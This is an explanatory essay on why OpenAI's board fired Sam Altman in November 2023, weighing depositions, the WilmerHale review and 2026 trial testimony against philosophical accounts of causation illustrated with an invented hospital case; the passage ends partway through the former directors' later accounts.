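# Did safety concerns cause OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman? What the question means and how to answer it

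## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how has it been explained?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The board wrote that Altman had not been candid enough with the directors for them to do their job. Many observers suspected that the real reason was AI safety, since the directors had a duty to make sure that advanced AI turned out well for the world and Altman was turning it into products very quickly. The people involved have since given several accounts, some under oath, that do not fully agree.

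### The company and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The work turned out to need billions of dollars, which donors were unlikely to give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, which was 100 times the original investment for the first round of investors. Everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

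The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the mission ranked ahead of profit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

At an ordinary company the shareholders can replace the directors. Here they could not. Under the bylaws a majority of the directors could add or remove a board member, and the board, according to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the week after the firing, answered to nobody but itself. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion and had no seat. (OpenAI has since reorganized. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit would keep control and hold shares worth about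 $130 billion.)

The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and lost three that year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had co-founded a competing AI lab; Shivon Zilis, a technology investor close to Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Helen Toner, one of them, later testified that the board had deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert and that Altman had contributed significantly to this. She said he tended to propose people with a commercial startup background. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published these parts of her testimony.

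Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

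The departures cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors had four. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, for a lawsuit that Musk had brought against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he agreed that he had waited for the board's makeup to change. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

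### From the dismissal to the return

Toner says the decision began when Sutskever confided his worries about Altman to her. He then talked with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo as he recalls, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever, who thought the board should fire Altman, wrote a 52-page memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. He also sent the board a second memo, about Brockman.

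On November 17, the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, telling him on a video call shortly before they announced it publicly. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair and from the board. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours.

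Investors and OpenAI's own executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday he was back at headquarters to negotiate. Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that would have put Anthropic's people in charge. He opposed the merger, and the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. On Sunday night the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

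Monday brought the staff letter. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and had produced no evidence against Altman, and they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, as Fortune (2023) reported. Published counts of the signatures vary because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gave about 500 at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon. The fullest count comes from a Financial Times report that ran as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023): 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day, or 97 percent. (A figure of 745 also circulates. The difference is trivial.)

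The letter is good evidence of Altman's support inside the company, but it doesn't help much in establishing why the board fired him, since one of the signatories' complaints was that the board had not explained itself.

Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, even though Murati had supplied the screenshots and Sutskever had written the memo and voted for the removal. Sutskever publicly apologized the same day. When asked in 2025 why he had changed sides, he said he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise. His reversal left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out.

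Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. In messages to staff on November 29, Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement and said that Brockman was back, Murati had returned to her old post, and Microsoft would get a non-voting board seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

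### Five competing explanations

People who have tried to explain the firing have mostly given one of these accounts, or a mixture of them:

- The directors no longer believed what Altman told them, and felt they could not oversee the company through a chief executive they did not trust.
- The directors thought OpenAI was building or releasing AI too fast or too carelessly, and removed Altman to change its course.
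- Senior executives, chiefly Sutskever and Murati, complained that Altman misled them and set them against one another, and the board acted to fix a management problem.
- Altman and his critics were in a struggle over who would control the board, and the critics moved while they had the votes.
- Some directors had ties to Anthropic's circle or to groups preoccupied with AI catastrophe, and acted out of those loyalties and beliefs.

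These accounts can be true together, and the same incident often supports more than one. McCauley, for instance, agreed in her deposition that one factor was Altman's assurance that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. If the assurance was false, Altman misled his directors about a safety check. Supporters of both the first and second accounts can therefore cite this episode. In much of the disagreement about the firing, people accept roughly the same incidents but differ over which aspect of them led the board to act.

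### The evidence, and when it appeared

In 2023 the public had only the board's announcement, the staff letter, some posts by the participants and many press reports that relied on unnamed sources. The rival explanations took hold anyway. When Altman returned, a report carried by PBS (2023) called the affair a power struggle and in the same sentence connected it with conflicts over how to build AI safely.

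In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but never released a full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as a cause.

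The weight the review deserves depends partly on the two men who commissioned it, who had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. McCauley had doubts about Taylor. Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, and she recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Neither Sutskever nor McCauley could judge the lawyers' work from the inside. A couple of months after the summary appeared, Toner gave the first detailed public account from any of the four in a podcast interview.

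Musk's lawsuit produced sworn evidence. In 2025 lawyers took depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath before a trial, from Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Early in 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions. They are much more specific than anything from 2023, and lawyers with opposing interests tested the answers. But the witnesses were recalling events from two years before, and Sutskever in particular often could not remember who had said what. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and supposed that the company was paying his lawyers. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he conceded that he had not checked her information with the other people it concerned.

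The trial followed in the spring of 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, who said that the decision had "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. Altman testified the next day and denied being dishonest. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) covered all three in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati also testified by video, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.

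### Musk v. Altman

These witnesses were testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was not meant to settle why the board had fired Altman. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit's mission and making money from doing so, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions, had himself favored a for-profit arm, and was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

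The firing entered the case as supporting evidence. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer objected several times that the board's procedures were irrelevant to the case. OpenAI's lawyer answered that a magistrate judge had already ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Before the trial, the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said that the case depended partly on whether jurors found the witnesses credible. The reasons four directors gave for distrusting Altman are relevant to his credibility.

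On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision, accepting the finding and dismissing the case. The time limit for suing was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity; The Decoder (2026) noted that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing.

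The verdict therefore decided nothing about the firing. The jurors found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued, so that conduct dates from 2021 or earlier, before the firing. A win for Musk would not have shown why the board fired Altman either, because no claim in the suit depended on the directors' motives. Musk called the outcome a calendar technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

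## What can it mean to say that a concern caused a decision?

When two people disagree about what caused a dismissal, sometimes one of them has the facts wrong. Often, though, they mean different things by "cause", so they can disagree even if they agree on everything that happened beforehand. An invented case makes these meanings easier to compare.

In her quarterly report, a hospital's director tells the board that 11 patients caught infections on the wards. A nurse then sends the board the ward records, which show 31. The board dismisses the director that Friday. The board worries about infections more than most hospital boards do, because an outbreak four years earlier killed six patients. The hospital's charter also requires it to put patients' safety ahead of the hospital's finances.

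Afterwards one member says the board dismissed the director for giving it false figures, and that infections played no part. Another says infections were crucial, because the board wouldn't have dismissed anyone over a false figure for parking income. Did concern about infections cause the dismissal?

### What would have happened without it

Under the most familiar test, the but-for test, X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. David Hume stated the idea in a sentence in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher David Lewis developed it into a theory in *Causation* (1973). Lewis first had to explain what makes a claim about an unreal situation true. He used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, and ranked them by how closely they resemble what actually happened. For example, the claim "the director would have kept her job if she had reported 31 infections"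 is true if some world where she reports 31 and keeps her job is closer to ours than any world where she reports 31 and loses it.

The closest world normally matches ours until just before the event in question. So the outbreak, the charter and the nurse stay the same, and only the number in the March report changes. In that world the board gets an honest report of a bad quarter. It probably demands a plan from the director and keeps her on. If so, the false report passes the test.

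The concern about infections is harder to test. If the members had cared about infections no more than other boards do, perhaps they would have reprimanded the director and moved on, in which case the concern passes the test too. But they had held this concern for four years, and no small change in March would remove it. Removing the outbreak might also remove the quarterly reports, and then there would be no false figures to discover. Lewis accepted some of this looseness, since he thought that judgments of similarity between worlds are vague and that causal claims are therefore vague too. A separate problem is how to remove a long-held belief without changing everything else.

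The test also counts many things as causes, including the nurse's letter, the rule that lets a majority of the board dismiss a director, and the director's appointment. Lewis intended this breadth, and he set aside the question of which cause deserves to be called "the" cause. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this view egalitarian. On this view, the flow of electricity to a laptop causes the sending of an email just as much as the sender's click does.

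### Where the but-for test goes wrong

The test lets in a great many causes, but it also misses some. Suppose the nurse's envelope also held proof that the director took bribes from a supplier, and that either discovery would have been enough for the board to dismiss her. If either the false figures or the bribes had been absent, the board would still have dismissed her for the other. Neither therefore passes the test, although the board clearly dismissed her because of something in the envelope.

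Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) discusses a barn that burns after lightning and a tramp's cigarette hit the straw at the same moment. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause doesn't clearly settle whether each one caused the fire, and that people are free to decide whether to say so. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them.

The test fails differently when one cause stops another from taking effect, which philosophers call preemption. In a version of the example without the bribes, the regional health authority had decided to remove the director over a budget overrun, but shelved the plan when it heard that the board had called a meeting about the false figures. If the director had reported honestly, the authority would have removed her anyway. The false figures therefore fail the but-for test, yet almost everyone would say that she lost her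 job because of them.

Lewis dealt with this version by following the chain of events. The board's vote depended on the false figures, and the director's removal depended on the vote, because by Friday the authority had stood down and nobody else was about to remove her. For Lewis, one event causes another if a chain of such dependences links them, even if the second would have happened without the first. To judge what would have happened without the vote, Lewis would suppose that the false figures were still there and the authority had still stood down. He would reject the objection that without the vote there would have been no false figures, and so the authority would have gone ahead, because it reasons backwards from the vote to its causes.

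The chain breaks, however, if the authority never heard about the meeting and had already mailed its order, due to arrive on Monday. The removal then no longer depends on the vote either, since without the vote the order would have ended her tenure three days later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) calls this late preemption, because nothing stops the backup until the effect has happened. Treating a Friday dismissal and a Monday dismissal as different events would restore the dependence, but it would also make a train strike that moved the meeting by a day a cause of the dismissal, which seems wrong. Lewis later called it obvious, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down.

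The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a way to repair the but-for test. We first list the things that could have gone either way, and how each depends on the others: whether the director misreported, whether the board voted, whether the authority's order took effect, and whether she lost her job. We then ask the but-for question again while holding some of these facts fixed, or "freezing" them. Here we freeze the fact that the authority's order never took effect. Without the false figures, the board would then have had nothing to vote on, and the director would have kept her job. So the false figures caused her removal. The authority's plan was not a cause, because it produced nothing on which her removal could depend.

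Halpern and Pearl's definition also gives an answer about the envelope containing two discoveries. It lets us suppose that the bribes never happened and then ask whether the false figures make a difference. They do, and the same goes for the bribes, so each counts as a cause. Halpern's later revision, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), permits freezing facts only as they actually were. On that version, the two discoveries together are the cause, and each is part of it.

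Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls this family of definitions by far the most influential and mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on it. One difficulty is that the verdict depends on what goes on the list. Someone who leaves out whether the authority's order took effect has nothing to freeze, and will conclude that the false figures made no difference. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments about particular causes are subjective to this extent. Some choices are still better than others, and a list that omits a live plan to remove the director is a bad one.

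### A needed part of a sufficient set

Mackie's own account starts with a house fire that investigators blamed on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby. Mackie took the investigators to mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. He called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

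Let A be the candidate cause, X the other conditions in its set, and Y all the other sets of conditions that would have brought about the result. A is an INUS condition if "A and X together, or else Y" is necessary and sufficient for the result, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Someone who says A caused the result is usually also claiming that A and X were present and Y was absent.

In the hospital example, A is the false report, X includes the nurse's letter, the voting rule and the members' concern about infections, and Y includes bribery and gross overspending. We could instead let A be the concern and move the false report into X. The report and the concern are both necessary parts of the same sufficient set, so the two board members who argue over which one "really" caused the dismissal are arguing about conditions that worked together. It makes little sense to attribute 60 percent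 of the dismissal to one and 40 percent to the other, because neither would have produced any part of a dismissal alone.

This holds only if the concern was a necessary part of the set. If any hospital board would dismiss a director who hid 20 infections, the concern was present but made no difference, and the first board member is right that it had nothing to do with the decision. On Mackie's account, the second member has to show that the false report and everything else would not have been enough without the unusual worry about infections.

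Mackie also describes a cricketer whose injury keeps him from batting, and whose substitute then drops a catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the loss, but the injury was, because it led to both. The hospital case could work the same way. Suppose the envelope held both the false figures and proof that the director had secretly closed the isolation ward, and either would have been enough, but only for a board that cared so much about infections. The board would still have dismissed her if one discovery had been missing, but not if it had lacked that concern. A standing condition can therefore pass the but-for test even when none of the events that prompted the decision does.

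### Triggers and what gives them their effect

False figures and concern about infections may belong to one set, but they contribute to the dismissal in different ways. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is one that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is what makes the trigger produce that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. With different software, the same hand movement might scroll the page.

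At the hospital, the discovery of the false figures triggered the dismissal. The outbreak four years earlier helped to structure it, by leaving the members with a concern that would lead them to respond to such a discovery with a dismissal. The discovery is the immediate cause, the change that set off the decision given the conditions already in place. The concern is one of those conditions, a background cause without which the discovery would not have led to dismissal, or would have been less likely to.

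A concern can be a background cause in one case and the trigger in another. Imagine that the board had known for a year that the director misstated her figures, and had put up with it. Then a board member's father catches an infection on one of the wards, and the next morning the member demands a vote on dismissing the director. In this case a sudden rise in concern triggers the dismissal, and the false figures are a background cause. To tell these cases apart, we need evidence about timing, chiefly about what changed shortly before the board acted and what had been the same for years.

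### Rather than what?

Mackie noticed that causal questions are often incomplete. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not before?" or "Why did he develop it when other men who had the same exposure to radiation did not?" Radiation can explain the timing, but not why he developed cancer and the other men didn't, because they were exposed to it too.

Schaffer argues in *Causal Contextualism* that claims about causes depend on comparisons like these, for the cause as well as the effect. Fully stated, such a claim has four parts: this rather than that caused one result rather than another. His example is a railway switch with three settings, which send the train to disaster on a broken track, slowly to the station, or quickly to the station. Someone sets the switch to the slow track, and the passengers arrive. Compared with the broken track, the setting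 caused them to arrive, but compared with the fast track, it caused them only to arrive late.

The explanation for the dismissal depends on which alternative it is compared with. The board dismissed the director now rather than last year because it found out about the false figures. Its concern about infections doesn't explain the timing, since the members were just as concerned last year. The false figures are not enough to explain why the board dismissed her rather than warned her, because a warning would have been a response to the same figures. Something else must explain that choice, such as how much the members worried about infections, what the charter required of them, or whether they had already warned her twice.

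It matters just as much what the cause is compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan steals a bike from a shop that catches every thief. She was arrested because she stole the bike rather than buying it, but not because she stole the bike rather than a canoe, since she would have been arrested for stealing the canoe too. Likewise, the director's false infection figures can be compared with true infection figures or with false parking figures. If the board would also have fired her for lying about parking, the subject of the lie made no difference and the board was punishing dishonesty as such. If the board would have overlooked a lie about parking, its concern about infections did make a difference. "She misled the board about infections" is true in both cases, so two people can quote it in support of opposite conclusions.

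The alternative must also be sensible. Schaffer (2010) applies the idea to courts in *Contrastive causation in the law*, and Weber and De Bal quote his proposal that the comparison there should be with lawful conduct. For the director, this suggests comparing the false report with an accurate one. Comparing it with no report would obscure whether the falsehood mattered, since the board might have dismissed her for silence too.

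Philosophers disagree about whether changing the comparison affects the truth of a causal claim or only its usefulness. Schaffer imagines an engineer who says the road caused an accident and a detective who says a drunk driver caused it, and he thinks both may be right. Lewis and Mackie would say that the road and the driver were both causes, and that each speaker mentions the one relevant to their job. This disagreement makes little difference to understanding a dismissal, because on either view, people who name a cause without naming the alternative leave out part of what they mean.

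### Concerns that nobody acts on

Unlike a house fire, a decision is made by people who have reasons. In his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Donald Davidson described a reason as an attitude in favor of something combined with a belief that the action would serve it. But a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, for some other reason. Davidson concluded that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her action.

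Suppose that one board member has disliked the director for years and also believes that false figures justify dismissal. She votes to dismiss. Her speech at the meeting is about the figures, but she would have given that speech in either case, so it is weak evidence of what moved her. (Courts that face mixed motives sometimes ask whether the decision would have been the same without the disputed one.)

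A concern can cause an action without being the reason for it, as Davidson later pointed out. A member's concern about the infections might make him want the director gone, and that thought might rattle him so much that his hand slips and presses the button for dismissal before he has made up his mind.

A concern can also cause a decision without being anyone's reason for it. One member, worried about the outbreak, has started reading ward statistics regularly. She notices that the nurse's numbers do not match the director's, and she votes for dismissal only because the director lied. She can truthfully say that infections were not among her reasons, even though nobody would have caught the lie if she had not been concerned about them.

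Concern can also affect how serious another reason seems. A member may vote because the director lied, and think the lie unforgivable because patients can die when the board has the wrong number. If asked whether infection was one of her reasons, she might honestly say yes one day and no another. What a member says about her reasons is good evidence of how she saw the decision, but much weaker evidence of what drew her attention to the problem or how she would have voted if she had cared less about infection.

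### Why people call one condition "the cause"

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that when many conditions contribute to an event, people treat the normal ones as background and pick out the abnormal ones as causes. Investigators blame a fire on a dropped cigarette rather than on oxygen, because oxygen is always present. What counts as normal varies with the observer. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority expects droughts and blames the government for failing to store food.

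Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain this pattern with counterfactuals. When something abnormal happens, people readily imagine the normal thing happening instead, and if that changes the outcome, they call the abnormal thing the cause. They seldom imagine a normal event not happening. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. In an experiment the paper cites, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen for an important message. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

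The director broke a rule and the board members were doing their duty, so most people would name the false figures as the cause and treat the concern as background. Someone who thinks the board was obsessed with infections will be tempted to name the concern instead, because they see nothing unusual in a director who makes her figures look better than they are, but find it strange that a board would dismiss her for it. The two observers disagree about what a normal board is like, though they may agree about every event and counterfactual.

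This invites the objection that calling something "the cause" tells us only about the speaker, not about the world. John Stuart Mill called the way people choose among conditions capricious, and Lewis dismissed it as "invidious discrimination". Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus who blame a forest fire on all the oxygen in the atmosphere, and they do not seem mistaken.

Hitchcock and Knobe reply that the choice is useful because it tends to pick out what someone should change. A student who fails a test would not have failed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Only the thought about drinking helps her. Similarly, a hospital that wants to avoid another such dismissal should hire a director who reports honestly rather than look for board members who care less about infections.

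Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, adds that the choices follow regular patterns, which suggests they are not arbitrary. People favor the abnormal condition as the cause when a result needs two conditions together, and the normal one when either would have been enough. Some causal judgments do not seem to depend on normality at all. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, her throw is the cause, however often either of them throws rocks. Likewise, changing people's interests or expectations could not make the health authority's shelved plan the cause of the director's dismissal. Woodward also points out that which causal question people ask depends on their interests, but the answer can still be right or wrong as a matter of fact.

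That reply seems right to me as far as particular questions go, though it leaves part of the objection standing.

 

If two people argue over "the cause" of the dismissal without saying what they are comparing the dismissal with, more evidence about the hospital will not settle the argument. If they ask instead why the board acted in March, or why it did not just issue a warning, the minutes and the members' testimony could show that one of them is wrong.

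### Three questions about OpenAI

Whether safety concerns caused OpenAI's board to fire Altman likewise combines several questions. What triggered the decision in November 2023, given that Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year? Why was that enough for a dismissal, when another board might have warned Altman or supervised him more closely? What would have happened if the four directors had been less worried about advanced AI in general, or had not objected to any of the company's particular decisions about safety?

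## Was loss of trust the immediate cause?

The directors gave their reason in the announcement of November 17, 2023. They wrote that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities," and that the board no longer had confidence in him to lead the company. OpenAI presented this as the outcome of a "deliberative review process". The directors alleged harm to their own oversight of the company. They did not accuse Altman of releasing anything dangerous or object to any product decision.

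Further down, the directors wrote that OpenAI existed to advance its mission and that it needed new leadership. They also said twice that Murati ran the company's safety functions, along with research and product. These remarks are only weak evidence of a safety motive, because the directors of this nonprofit could hardly have replaced its chief executive without mentioning the mission, and safety was part of Murati's job.

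More explanations came out over the weekend, and they did not obviously agree. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* collected three of them. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took to mean the company had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees on Saturday that the board had acted because of "a breakdown in communication", not because of malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote on Sunday evening that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different".

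Neither Lightcap nor Shear had taken part in the decision, and both needed to keep the company together. The board's own statement that Sunday is better evidence. Field (2026) quotes it in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The board said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company as its mandate required, and that removing him was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". The first claim repeats Friday's complaint, and the second is close to what Sutskever told the staff. The two are consistent if the directors thought they were protecting the mission by removing someone they could not supervise.

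In December, Toner also told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, though she would not describe the incidents behind it (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She said the goal had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. In a post after she left the board, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

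### The WilmerHale review

The lawyers whom Taylor and Summers hired that month could see far more than any reporter. They read the documents, interviewed the old directors, and examined the management and governance complaints brought to the old board, as well as other issues they identified themselves. They briefed Taylor and Summers several times as they worked.

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers who reviewed the firing found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman "precipitated" the events of November 17. They also judged that the directors' announcement had accurately described the decision and its reasons. That second finding deserves more attention, because many people had taken the directors' complaint about Altman's candor for a cover story. The lawyers added that the directors had expected the removal to ease internal management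 problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

They then said that the decision, in the summary's words, "did not arise out of concerns" about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The list leaves out what Altman had told the directors themselves, as we would expect if that was the complaint.

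The lawyers criticized the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That phrase concerns what the directors were obliged to do, and conduct that doesn't oblige a board to fire a chief executive can still be the reason it fires him. Some readers infer from the phrase that the lawyers caught Altman in no outright lies, reasoning that a board must dismiss a chief executive who lies to it. They may be right, but the lawyers could have written the same sentence if they thought he had misled the directors in small ways, or if they could not tell whether he had lied.

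Only the company's summary is public, which limits how far anyone can check all this. Fortune (2024) noted on the day the summary appeared that it did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the dismissal. Zilis, the former director, told the jury in 2026 that she was troubled most by the company's failure, in her view, to tell the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She had left the board before the firing and is close to Musk, so her testimony shows little more than that the summary left an informed person unsatisfied.

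The two main findings do not deserve equal confidence. OpenAI had just expressed full confidence in Altman, and it had every reason to welcome a finding that safety had nothing to do with his removal. It had less reason to publish that its directors had stopped trusting him. ("Breakdown in trust" is admittedly a gentle phrase, which leaves open whose fault it was.)

### What the directors said later

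In May 2024 Toner described on a podcast how the distrust had built up. She said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for why an incident was no big deal or why the directors had misread it. After years of this, she said, all four directors who fired him concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She called this a completely unworkable position for a board.

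She and McCauley also defended the dismissal in The Economist, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect the public-interest mission. Members of the new board replied there a few days later. According to Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, they cited the WilmerHale findings to dispute that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, and they said Altman had been "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact. Their good experience of him may be relevant to whether the old directors judged him fairly, but it isn't evidence of what those directors believed in November 2023.

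Sutskever's deposition in October 2025 gave the public a sworn account of the 52-page memo he wrote before the firing. The memo is more valuable evidence than most later statements because he wrote it before anyone had a staff revolt to explain away or a lawsuit to win, and because he meant it for only three readers and tried to keep it from everyone else. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination".

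The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also shows that Sutskever had told the independent directors all this in conversation, and they had expressed concern, before they asked him for screenshots. The memo therefore documented a worry the directors already had. Sutskever said he meant to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

The pieces Sutskever described were mostly about management. One section, on setting people against each other, concerned Daniela Amodei and Murati. It also covered Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which he made before leaving to found Anthropic with Daniela and others. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing these demands. Elsewhere, Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that Altman had subtly retaliated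 against Murati for her feedback. One section did concern safety, specifically Altman's alleged lie to Murati about whether a model needed an internal safety review.

Sutskever was writing to persuade, so he may have led with the charge he thought would move his readers most. Even if he did, he expected them to respond to dishonesty.

Sutskever confirmed the accusation at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time" and considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

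Toner told the jury that there was "no one single cause". The pattern she went on to describe, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported it, was about honesty and oversight, so she meant only that no single incident had led the board to fire Altman. Her remark is therefore consistent with the claim that distrust was the cause.

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 was one incident in the pattern. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, since she was used to the board not knowing much. According to Robertson and colleagues, she concluded from this that Altman "was not motivated" to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis, who was still a director then, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about hearing nothing in advance, and that this was the first complaint about Altman she raised internally. Her testimony is useful support because she did not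 vote on the firing, although OpenAI's lawyer mocked her for recalling messages on the stand that she had not recalled in her deposition.

Even if someone had told Toner about ChatGPT before its launch, the other incidents would probably have led the directors to the same view of Altman. The launch would then fail the but-for test, and each of the other incidents might fail it alone, though the distrust they produced together could still pass.

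McCauley's account was similar but harsher. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior leaders. She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behavior and said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said that other people at the company had begun to copy him. She called the result a "toxic culture of lying", a phrase that Atkins (2026) quotes in the headline.

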